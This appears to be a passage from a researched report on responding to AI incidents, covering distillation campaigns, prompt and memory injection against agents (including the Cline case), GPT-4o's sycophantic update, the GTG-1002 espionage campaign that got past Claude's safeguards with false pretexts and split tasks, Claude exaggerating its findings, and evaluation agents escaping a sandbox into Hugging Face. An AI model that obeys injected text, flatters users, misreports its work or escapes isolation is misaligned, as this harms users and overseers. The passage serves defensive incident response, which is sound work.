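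The provider can detect copying sooner by counting queries across linked accounts. If it groups accounts by payment method and prompt structure, and investigates any group that sends 10,000 similar prompts, the example campaign reaches that threshold in under six hours, with 0.8% of its queries answered. If the provider can link only one account in ten, the campaign reaches the threshold after 2.4 days and 100,000 answers. Closing only the linked accounts would leave the other nine-tenths running.

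Neither method catches a laboratory that buys conversation logs, because the provider sees only the real customers who held the conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts.

### Choosing a response

A provider can partly contain copying through queries, which it can't do once weights are stolen. It can't take back the answers it has already given, but it can stop answering the copier's queries and deny the copier access to its next model.

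Rate limits slow a campaign and are easy to reverse if the suspicion is wrong. Closing accounts is more decisive, but resellers replace closed accounts, so the provider should close the whole linked group at once and block its payment methods. Anthropic says that resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. When a key is stolen, the provider should revoke it and warn its owner instead of closing the account.

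Waiting to gather evidence lets the attacker collect more answers. Anthropic learned a lot by detecting MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. But in the example above, a week of watching would give the attacker about 292,000 answers, nearly a quarter of the total.

The US agencies recommend changing the model's answers, a less visible response. According to Help Net Security, a provider can shorten the reasoning, vary the style or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. The agencies warn that the copying companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

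Secret changes to answers do the most damage when the provider wrongly suspects a customer of distillation. Willison (2026) objected in June when Anthropic announced silent interventions in some answers about AI development, by its estimate affecting about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. The policy wasn't aimed at distillation, but a wrongly suspected customer would have the same complaint. Forwarded requests make the problem worse, because the person reading a deliberately poor answer may be a Kimi user who doesn't know the request was forwarded. A provider that isn't sure a customer is distilling its model should refuse openly or shorten the reasoning, and should never insert errors.

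A provider can block a particular copying method for everyone by changing the service. Claude's reasoning goes to developers in encrypted form, and they send it back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers edited the earlier conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. The service now checks whether the conversation has changed. If it has, the service returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the reasoning. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can use it, so transcripts are less useful after a ban. Honest developers may also have to rewrite software that summarises old messages or changes tools midway through a conversation.

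Anthropic claimed in October, according to EconoTimes, that its safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, while its classifiers could block fewer than 0.1% of benign requests. Both numbers are the company's own early results, and the first presumably excludes traffic that it fails to recognise as distillation. For a service with 100 million benign requests a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 wrongly blocked, so customers need a quick way to appeal.

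Legal action is slow, and a foreign laboratory behind a reseller is hard to reach. A provider could sue over breach of its terms or report the stolen cards and keys as fraud, but both require records that tie the accounts to a company. The provider should restrict access to these records because they can contain data about people who never chose to deal with the provider. Free Press Journal reports that the forwarded traffic included live credentials for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police system.

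### What the playbooks add

CoSAI lists "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook organisations should have, but none of its six sample playbooks covers it. The closest, for stolen cloud credentials, can help block the attacker's access but doesn't deal with the stolen model. CoSAI also suggests that teams rehearse responding to model extraction, and its log field for token use can reveal heavy scraping.

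The JCDC playbook is useful once a developer is ready to tell others about the theft. Developers' safety frameworks deal with weights mainly through security standards meant to prevent theft. For distillation, the September advisory is the closest to a working guide, and it lists signs to look for and matching countermeasures. For stolen weights, developers will have to write the remaining response steps themselves, including tests of how the model could be misused without refusals, and they should do so before a theft occurs.

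## Responding to an assistant or agent taken over through its inputs

An attacker can take over an assistant without copying or changing its weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts a hostile instruction in a user message, a web page, a retrieved document or the system's stored memory. The model may follow this instruction as if its operator had written it. It acts with the permissions it already has, so an assistant that can read a manager's mailbox can read it for the attacker. National Law Review explains that US agencies don't count the result as a control incident, because an adversary wrote the instruction.

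An attack through inputs doesn't change the model's weights, so the weights file still matches its hash and retraining would repair nothing. Responders have to find the hostile text, remove it from every place that stores it, and cut off any access it gave the attacker. They should also keep the affected conversations out of future training data, because training on the hostile text could poison the weights.

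### First signs

In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), consultants at Deloitte Italy, point out that when a chatbot gives one customer another customer's data, the network records an ordinary successful request. They suggest watching for unusual sequences of tool calls, sudden increases in document searches, and a burst of refusals followed by a request that succeeds, which can mean that someone tried different wordings until one worked.

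Output filters can miss the attack too. In research that CoSAI summarises, text hidden in a paper's appendix pushed ChatGPT towards a favourable peer review, and the answer broke no content policy.

Investigators should reconstruct the attack from logs, since a rerun may not reproduce it. A model asked to help with the logs may refuse to analyse the hostile material because of its safety training. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend having an alternative ready, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment. That model should have no tools, because the text under investigation could take it over as well.

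### Containment by architecture

CoSAI recommends different containment measures for different designs. The last column below spells out what to copy in each case.

| System | What to disable or restrict | What to purge or quarantine | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Suspicious inputs and unsafe outputs, through stricter filters | Nothing, once the session has ended | Prompts, raw outputs and settings |
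| Chatbot with memory | Any sharing between sessions | Memory and conversation history | The memory store, with the date and session behind each entry |
| Assistant that retrieves documents | Search results that nobody has checked | The suspect data source | The documents and the search index |
| Agent with tools | Its tools, and any permission the task doesn't need | Unfinished tasks | The log of tool calls and a list of current permissions |

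An agent that also retrieves documents needs the measures for both documents and tools.

For a plain chatbot, CoSAI also suggests reducing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. This is a doubtful defence against injection, because a lower temperature makes the model give its most likely response more often. If that response is to obey the hostile text, the attack becomes more reliable.

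The team makes the copy first because several of these measures destroy evidence. A memory reset deletes the hostile entry and the record of when and in which session it was created. The team then can't tell how long the attack lasted, which other agents read the entry or what wording to search for elsewhere. The team can still block tools and revoke tokens before it makes the copy. CoSAI's list of what to copy includes the model's weights, but a matching hash is enough in this kind of incident.

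A copy also lets the team recover useful data after a full reset. If a hotel chain's assistant remembers guests' allergies, for example, the team can restore the entries made before the first hostile one and have staff check the later ones.

### Four playbooks as one procedure

CoSAI has separate playbooks for prompt injection, memory injection (MINJA), Poison-RAG and AgentPoison. Their steps are similar enough for a team to run them as one procedure:

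1. Flag suspicious text in prompts, memory entries, document tags or search patterns.
2. Find where the text is stored.
3. Isolate it.
4. Send the security team the logs and a copy of the text.
5. Have a person inspect the text and confirm the attack.
6. Clean up, and reset the agent if necessary.
7. Record the incident.

The location of the text determines how to isolate it and clean up.

| Location of the hostile text | Isolation | Clean-up |
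|---|---|---|
| A user's message | Suspend the session | Review the prompt history |
| A retrieved page or document | Remove it from the results or rank it lower | Apply stricter checks to the source |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline | Review the configuration before restarting |
| The agent's memory (MINJA) | Block the affected part of the memory and isolate the session | Delete or relabel the entries, then reset or retrain the agent if its planning has changed |
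| Tags on stored items (Poison-RAG) | Take the item out of the search index | Correct the tags and rebuild the index |
| Memory or documents linked to a trigger (AgentPoison) | Quarantine the linked records | Delete them, update the index and reset the agent |

Memory injection is easy to misread in the logs. In MINJA, the attacker only chats with the agent, and the agent writes the false entry itself, so a search for unauthorized access to the memory store will find nothing. The entry may do no harm until another user asks about a particular patient or product. The team should trace each suspicious entry to the session that produced it, then check everything else that came from the same user.

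In Poison-RAG, the attacker changes only an item's tags. CoSAI notes that hiding a popular item this way is easier than promoting an obscure one, so the first complaint may come from a seller whose product no longer appears in recommendations. Standard relevance scores can look normal during the attack, so the team should compare how often each item appeared before and after its tags changed.

The AgentPoison attack plants records in an agent's data store, and the agent retrieves them when a request contains the attacker's trigger. In the 2024 research on the attack, accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so a good score on those requests is no evidence that the team has removed the planted records.

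If an agent wrote a false memory after reading a hostile document, it may read the document again and write the memory back after the team deletes it. The team should therefore remove the document and rebuild the index before deleting the memories and summaries that came from the document.

The first step in the prompt injection playbook is to scan for known attack templates and close the case if there are none. This is a weak test because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways. A case with a credible complaint or an unexplained tool call should stay open even when the scan is clean.

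More seriously, none of the four playbooks includes a step to revoke the agent's credentials. The framework's general response plan calls for replacing keys and tokens, but the only sample playbook with such a step is the one for stolen cloud credentials. Responders should add this step whenever the hijacked system had tools.

### Containment by authorisation

An agent may run on one machine while holding tokens for a mailbox, a code repository and a customer database elsewhere. Disconnecting the machine doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the tokens, and a customer can't disconnect an agent that runs on a vendor's servers. *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026), written for the security vendor Reco, therefore defines containment as revoking the agent's grant, its standing permission to use a service. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted containment based on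 an agent's permissions, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST's report lists this approach among the areas that need more work.

In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that Drift, an AI sales chat agent, used to log in to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, they took data from more than 700 organisations and searched it for further credentials. The theft didn't involve prompt injection, but it shows how much access valid tokens can give an attacker. Isolating a computer at any of those organisations would not have stopped the attackers.

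The team has to revoke both the agent's grants and its tokens, the temporary passes that the agent obtains under a grant. If the team revokes only a token, the agent can obtain another, and if the team revokes only the grant, the current token may keep working. Okta, which sells identity software, warns that disabling an agent in its product prevents new tokens but leaves existing ones valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them. Someone holding a token with an hour left could send 3,600 more requests at one request a second.

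For a hijacked agent with tools, the team should:

1. Pause the agent and withdraw its grants at every service.
2. Revoke its live tokens.
3. Replace every password and key that it could read, including those it apparently never used.
4. Remove any accounts, keys or mail-forwarding rules that it created.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that each one fails.

The team's list of what the compromised session could reach should include the documents the session could retrieve and any other systems that trusted its output, as Meghnagi and colleagues recommend.

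Nakash advises collecting evidence early, since it may be spread across identity, application and vendor logs. The entries may also look harmless, because a hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity. Six national cyber agencies warned in May 2026 that the resulting logs can "appear legitimate and delay detection", according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*.

Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Meghnagi and colleagues set a more useful target of revoking an agent's access to one service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. A company could then cut off an assistant's access to email but let it keep answering questions.

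### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers have installed millions of times. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent to sort problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. This agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report, and the report's title went straight into its prompt.

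The sorting agent couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of temporary build files with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker could use a prompt injection to plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and then steal the publishing tokens. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account. *Clinejection* is by Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, writing as adnanthekhan.

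| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removes the sorting agent and starts replacing credentials |
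| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work, and Khan forwards the warning |
| February 11 | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0; it also revokes the token that day |
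| February 24 | Cline publishes its post-mortem |

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a harmless and unrelated program, but left the tool itself unchanged, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

Cline took no action for 39 days after the first report. It then quickly removed the vulnerable agent but failed to revoke one of the tokens. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library that distributes the command-line tool. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Testing the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

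The anonymous warning gave Cline another chance to find the mistake. In its reply on February 11, the company cited an audit that had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct, but it could not rule out that someone had stolen a token and not yet used it to publish anything.

Rizwan describes the exposure window as small, at about eight hours, which is how long the altered version was the latest available. The token worked for eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it, and the flaw that exposed the token dated from December 21.

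Neither account proves that the thief came in through the sorting agent. Khan presumes so, and the failed nightly jobs fit that explanation, but he says it is unclear how the tampering began. Cline had to replace the tokens in any case, because the flaw had exposed them.

Cline's repairs mostly removed access. It abandoned the sorting agent and decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and unable to run commands. Release jobs that handle credentials no longer use the cache. npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token, and each one carries a signed record linking it to its source code. Staff must also check that revoked credentials no longer work. Khan had advised publishing nightly builds under separate names, so that the nightly credentials couldn't publish a production release, but Rizwan's list of repairs doesn't include this.

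### What "fixed" can mean

Cline could do without its sorting agent, but many companies want to keep using an agent after an attacker has hijacked it. No patch reliably stops a model from following injected text. *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article in SC Media, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the proposed defences they tested. The article argues that only adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, are a meaningful test.

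A single success rate for a prompt injection is hard to interpret. When Khan tested his injection on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. A newer model may resist that wording but still follow an injection worded differently.

Filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers and make others work harder, but a persistent attacker can still get through. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the filter misses only 0.1%, the chance is still about 39%. Each attempt also takes little effort for someone who plants text on public web pages. According to SC Media, Google found 32% more malicious attempts in a public web archive in February 2026 than in November 2025.

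Narrower permissions limit the damage a successful attempt can do. If the assistant can export all 100,000 customer records, one successful attempt may expose them all. If it can read only the record of the customer it is serving, each successful attempt exposes one record, and 500 attempts against the weaker filter would expose about five.

Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the usual form of data theft but may make the agent much less useful. After an incident, a sensible compromise is to restore one connection at a time and require human approval before the agent sends anything out.

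NIST favours similar limits. Its principles for agent identity, published on October 27, 2026, call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and state that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Google DeepMind's CaMeL design applies the same idea by having the model propose an action and a conventional program outside the model decide whether to allow it. SC Media says that no production-grade version exists yet, and NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all its principles.

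Permissions are also easier to test than filters. A filter that stops every injection the team tries may still miss one worded differently. To test a permission, the team can bypass the model, send the forbidden request straight to the service with the agent's own credentials, and check that the service refuses it. One refusal is enough for that request until someone changes the settings.

Either repair can break something else, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of attack and ordinary-use tests before the system returns to service. The team should then record which attack wordings it tested and what the agent could still access if a different wording worked. Whoever approves the restart accepts the remaining risk.

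## Responding to harmful output and misuse when nothing has been broken into

A model can cause harm without being hijacked, either by malfunctioning and giving a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, or through misuse, when it competently helps a customer commit a crime. In neither case does the response team have an attacker's text to find and delete, as it would after a hijacking. Raunak and Cihon class both as AI-induced incidents, and a provider can use many of the same controls against them, from filters to withdrawal of the model. After a malfunction the provider has to repair the system, but after misuse it has to deal with a person who may well try again.

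Unlike NIST's working definition, Brennen's definition of an AI incident includes potential harm. This suits responders better, because a team that finds a dangerous answer in its logs shouldn't wait for someone to follow it before responding.

### Measuring the fault

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers 30,000 questions a day. A father complains that when he asked about a painkiller for his four-year-old, it replied with the adult dose. The team first collects similar reports from the call centre, branch staff, the assistant's feedback buttons and social media. Microsoft warns that many organisations have no alerts for unusual outputs or sudden increases in user reports, so complaints may be their first sign of a problem.

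Complaints show what kind of fault to look for but not how common it is, because most people who receive a wrong dose have no reason to doubt it. The team asks pharmacists to check 1,000 answers drawn at random from the logs, and they find one wrong dose. This suggests about 30 wrong doses a day, but an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from one in 40,000 answers to one in 180, or roughly one to 170 wrong doses a day. Even the low figure justifies acting at once when the patients are children.

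Biased output needs a different measurement, one that compares results across many people, because no single answer may look wrong. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women with similar qualifications. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three in a sample of 100 applicants of each sex, but only about one time in 400 in a sample of 1,000 of each.

### The first hour and the first day

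Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks inputs known to cause harm, turns on filters or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it extends these measures to related cases. It then fixes the problem at its source over days or weeks. Microsoft also wants at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing its cause.

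The pharmacy chain could add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. This takes minutes, but the model may not always follow the instruction. A filter that checks finished answers doesn't depend on the model following it, but may miss a dose given in teaspoons. The team can use both. If 2% of questions concern children's doses, pharmacists would have to answer 600 a day. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, or four pharmacists. If the chain can't spare them, it should block the topic and send people to a branch.

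If the complaints began after an update, the team can roll it back. Withdrawing the assistant altogether makes sense if wrong doses also appear in answers on topics the team can't separate from the rest.

During the first day, the team looks for related errors, such as wrong doses for pregnant women or people with kidney disease. Microsoft recommends automating this search, because a faulty safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one. Microsoft also calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution, because adversaries adapt. The lists fail even when nobody is trying to evade them, because ordinary users phrase the same question in many ways.

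### Finding the cause

To find the cause, the team reruns the failing questions on a copy of the system, changing the model version, prompt, documents or settings one at a time. It should start from the faulty version and remove recent changes one by one. Adding them one by one to the old version can miss a fault that appears only when two changes are present together.

The team needs records of those changes. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one company retrains another's model on wrongly labelled data, and a third company uses the retrained model to plan production. Neither supplier kept logs of the retraining, so nobody finds the cause of the bad plans, and the customer ends the contract.

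In the pharmacy's case, the team finds that the document store lacks the children's leaflets for some medicines, so the software retrieves the adult ones instead. The team adds the missing leaflets and now has to show that this worked.

### How many clean answers support the repair

The team wants to claim that a fault seen once in 1,000 answers now affects fewer than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 randomly chosen answers without a single wrong dose. Pharmacists would need about 167 hours to check them at 20 seconds per answer.

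A good repair can fail this test. If the fault is now exactly ten times rarer, 30,000 answers will contain three wrong doses on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Even if the fault is 100 times rarer, the chance of seeing none is only 74%. The team can decide beforehand to tolerate one wrong dose, but it then needs about 47,400 answers to support the same claim.

Testing only the kind of question that led to wrong doses takes much less work. If all the wrong doses occur in the 2% of questions about children, a rate of one in 1,000 overall means one in 20 among those questions. Showing that the rate has fallen tenfold, to one in 200, then takes 600 answers with no wrong doses. Pharmacists can check them in under three and a half hours.

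The figure of one in 20 comes from a single wrong dose, so the team should also run 600 such questions through a copy of the faulty version. Suppose 30 answers are wrong. The faulty version's error rate was then probably between 3.4% and 7.1%. To claim a tenfold improvement on even the 3.4% rate, the team needs about 900 answers from the fixed version with no errors. The team also has to vary the questions.

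Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, since real users will ask things the team didn't think of. The pharmacists could keep checking all 600 daily answers about children's doses before customers see them. If a week passed with no harmful answers, they would have checked 4,200, enough to put the rate for these questions below about one in 1,400.

### Putting right the harm already done

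The repair doesn't help parents who were already given a wrong dose. If the leaflets were missing for three weeks, the logs contain about 12,600 answers on children's doses, and perhaps 630 are wrong. Software can compare each dose with the official tables, and pharmacists can check the mismatches. The chain then contacts the customers who got wrong answers, starting with the medicines most dangerous in overdose, and puts a notice in its app for anyone it can't identify.

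Microsoft advises organisations to state what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. Here the chain can name the medicines and dates and tell parents whom to call. After a biased recruitment decision, the employer should give an explanation and also have people reassess the rejected applicants while there are still jobs to offer.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says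 quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28 it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The tests before release had looked good, but none of them checked for sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't told its expert testers to look for it either, though some of them said the model felt slightly off. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave this result more weight than the testers' doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

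The trial was a weak test for sycophancy. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its trials, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in them. According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately may together have weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

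The rollback removed the unwanted behaviour along with the update's intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its account gives no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much the rollback helped. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the restored version may have been somewhat sycophantic too.

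Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised that behavioural faults, including hallucination and deception, could block a release even when the trial results look good. It also planned early tests with volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, because it hadn't announced this one.

OpenAI acted within hours of recognising the problem, and the prompt change spared users another day of the full effect while the rollback ran. It did less about harm already done. Its account mentions no attempt to reach people who had acted on the model's encouragement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The people affected would have been hard to find, because encouragement has no fixed wording to search for, but OpenAI could still have used a notice in ChatGPT to tell users which days' conversations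 to treat with caution.

### Detecting and stopping a customer who does harm

When a customer misuses a working model, each request may look harmless. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that seemed legitimate on their own.

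A filter that examines one request at a time would struggle with this, but the pattern of use was more revealing. The accounts kept up several operations per second, faster than any person could work, and sent far more data than they received as text. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. An authorised security tester could produce similar traffic, so a provider also needs a way to ask customers for proof that the owner of the target systems has agreed to the test.

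The investigation took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

Banning the attackers' accounts didn't end the intrusions already under way. In one case, Claude had created a user account on a victim's system so that the attackers could return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove that access, so warning them was at least as important as the ban. A useful warning lists the affected machines, accounts and credentials, and the time of each action.

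Before closing an account, the provider should save its prompts, outputs, tool calls, login addresses and payment details for the authorities. It also has to check the model's reports of what it did. Claude, for example, often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. If the provider passed on such reports unchecked, police could spend days investigating a break-in that never happened.

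Some bans leave too little evidence to learn from. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more, but chose the ones with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Critics of the GTG-1002 report objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file hashes, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection, as does a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

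Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations, but others still can't search their logs for signs of the attackers, and independent researchers can't check Anthropic's account.

The critics also questioned how much the AI had done. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Klein said that people had done the hardest part, building the software framework around Claude, and had reviewed its results before it moved on. He thought the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. Both accounts can be true if the percentage covers only the work done once the framework existed. But Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out that readers can't tell which tasks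 AI sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well.

Klein based the attribution to China on the choice of targets and on overlaps with earlier state-sponsored groups, among other evidence. The operators also kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one. This doubt matters to governments, but Anthropic's first steps would have been to close the same accounts and warn the same victims whoever was behind the attack.

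### When closing accounts isn't enough

A banned customer can open another account or use someone else's. In September 2026, Anthropic described attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers obtained a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks. In that time, they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit. One operator also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

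Three weeks is a long time, given that criminals in another case in the same report went from first access to mass data theft in hours. Usage alerts on each key could help its owner notice sooner.

Attackers can also move to another model. Anthropic says the methods it described in November 2025 have spread to every class of attacker it investigates. Anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of GTG-1002's software. A developer has no more control over an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines than over a thief with stolen weights. It can only publish a safer version and warn likely targets.

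### The graded responses in "Deployment corrections"

Much of the thinking about restricting a model after release goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wanted developers to have intermediate options between leaving a dangerous model alone and switching it off. They based much of their list of options on work by Shevlane and colleagues, and took their four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up) from NIST's older guide to incident handling.

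The table shows their five groups of restrictions. The last two columns add where each is most useful and where it falls short.

| Restriction | Examples | Most useful against | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some customers, or admit only approved ones | Misuse by customers the provider can identify | Attackers return or take over approved accounts |
| Frequency | Cap prompts, tool calls or the number of users | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation | One dangerous answer may be enough |
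| Capabilities | Filter outputs, stop customers' fine-tuning, limit autonomy | A particular kind of dangerous output | Honest users lose the same ability |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, limit tools, offer a narrower model | Malfunctions in critical settings | The provider has to know what customers use the model for |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it | Severe harm that narrower measures can't contain | Everything built on the model stops working |

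Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the limit on prompts per hour, and its customers use the extra capacity to run agents, some of which help destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the people responsible and adding other controls. O'Brien and colleagues suggest triggering restrictions automatically when a failure could spread quickly, and having people decide cases that need careful thought.

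*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included these corrections in a wider plan with several layers of protection. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still had no detailed plans for handling incidents after release.

Developers have since used many of the measures. OpenAI's rollback withdrew one version without closing the service, and Anthropic combined account bans with better classifiers for cyberattacks. Microsoft has added time limits for the early stages. The companies may not have taken these ideas from O'Brien and colleagues, since security teams had long blocked users and reversed updates.

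Companies' formal commitments are narrower. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, found measures against misuse of dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting deployment. Those conditions concern severe capabilities that emerge before the safeguards are ready, so they would not have guided OpenAI's response to a model that flattered its users.

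### What withdrawal costs the people who depend on a model

O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products came to rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to build on it. Stopping a model that has been part of a hospital's or an energy company's software for a year could cause deaths or large financial losses. Customers may also switch to a less careful competitor, in which case the cautious developer loses business without making anyone safer.

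The GPT-4o rollback caused little disruption by comparison. Users got back a version they had been using the week before, and few could have come to depend on the update in four days. Rolling it back six months later would have disrupted many more habits and products. Acting early therefore reduces the disruption from a withdrawal as well as the harm from the fault.

OpenAI says it learned from the episode how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who relies on it during a crisis could suffer if it suddenly disappeared or changed its manner, but is also among those most at risk from a model that encourages harmful impulses. The provider should therefore still fix the fault, while explaining the change and pointing users to other help.

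If the pharmacy chain shut down its whole assistant to prevent 30 wrong doses a day, it would also remove 29,970 other answers, and some customers would guess instead of asking a pharmacist. Referring 600 questions to staff would prevent most of the same harm while keeping most of the other answers. The case for broad restrictions is stronger for misuse, because the victims of a cyberattack may get no benefit from the model and can't protect themselves by not using it.

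O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback with customers in advance, such as a less capable model or a human operator. They also suggest letting approved safety-critical customers keep their access during a wider restriction. But in another of their invented cases, the company refuses this exception because attackers might take over the approved accounts. The three weeks of attacks through a stolen key show that this fear is realistic. An exception should therefore cover only what the customer can't do without. For example, an ambulance service might keep the function that sorts emergency calls but lose the ability to run code.

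## Responding to an agent that acts outside its instructions

When an agent breaks into a company's server without anyone telling it to, the agent's operator has to stop it, find out what it did, and decide when it or any similar agent may run again. There is no customer to ban or hostile text to delete, because the operator started the run itself and nobody told the agent to attack. The operator usually owns the machines the agent runs on and holds the logs.

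The fullest advice on responding to such an agent is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October document that defined the control incident. Seven of its ten practices cover the operator's own work, from limiting an agent's access to restarting it, and the last three cover telling victims, government and the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

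It is voluntary, and no organisation appears to have published results from following it. The best-known incidents happened before October, so they can show where a practice might have helped but not how well it works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation that should have been isolated. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the AI agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the surrounding infrastructure and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, and the campaign involved four accounts on four outside services.

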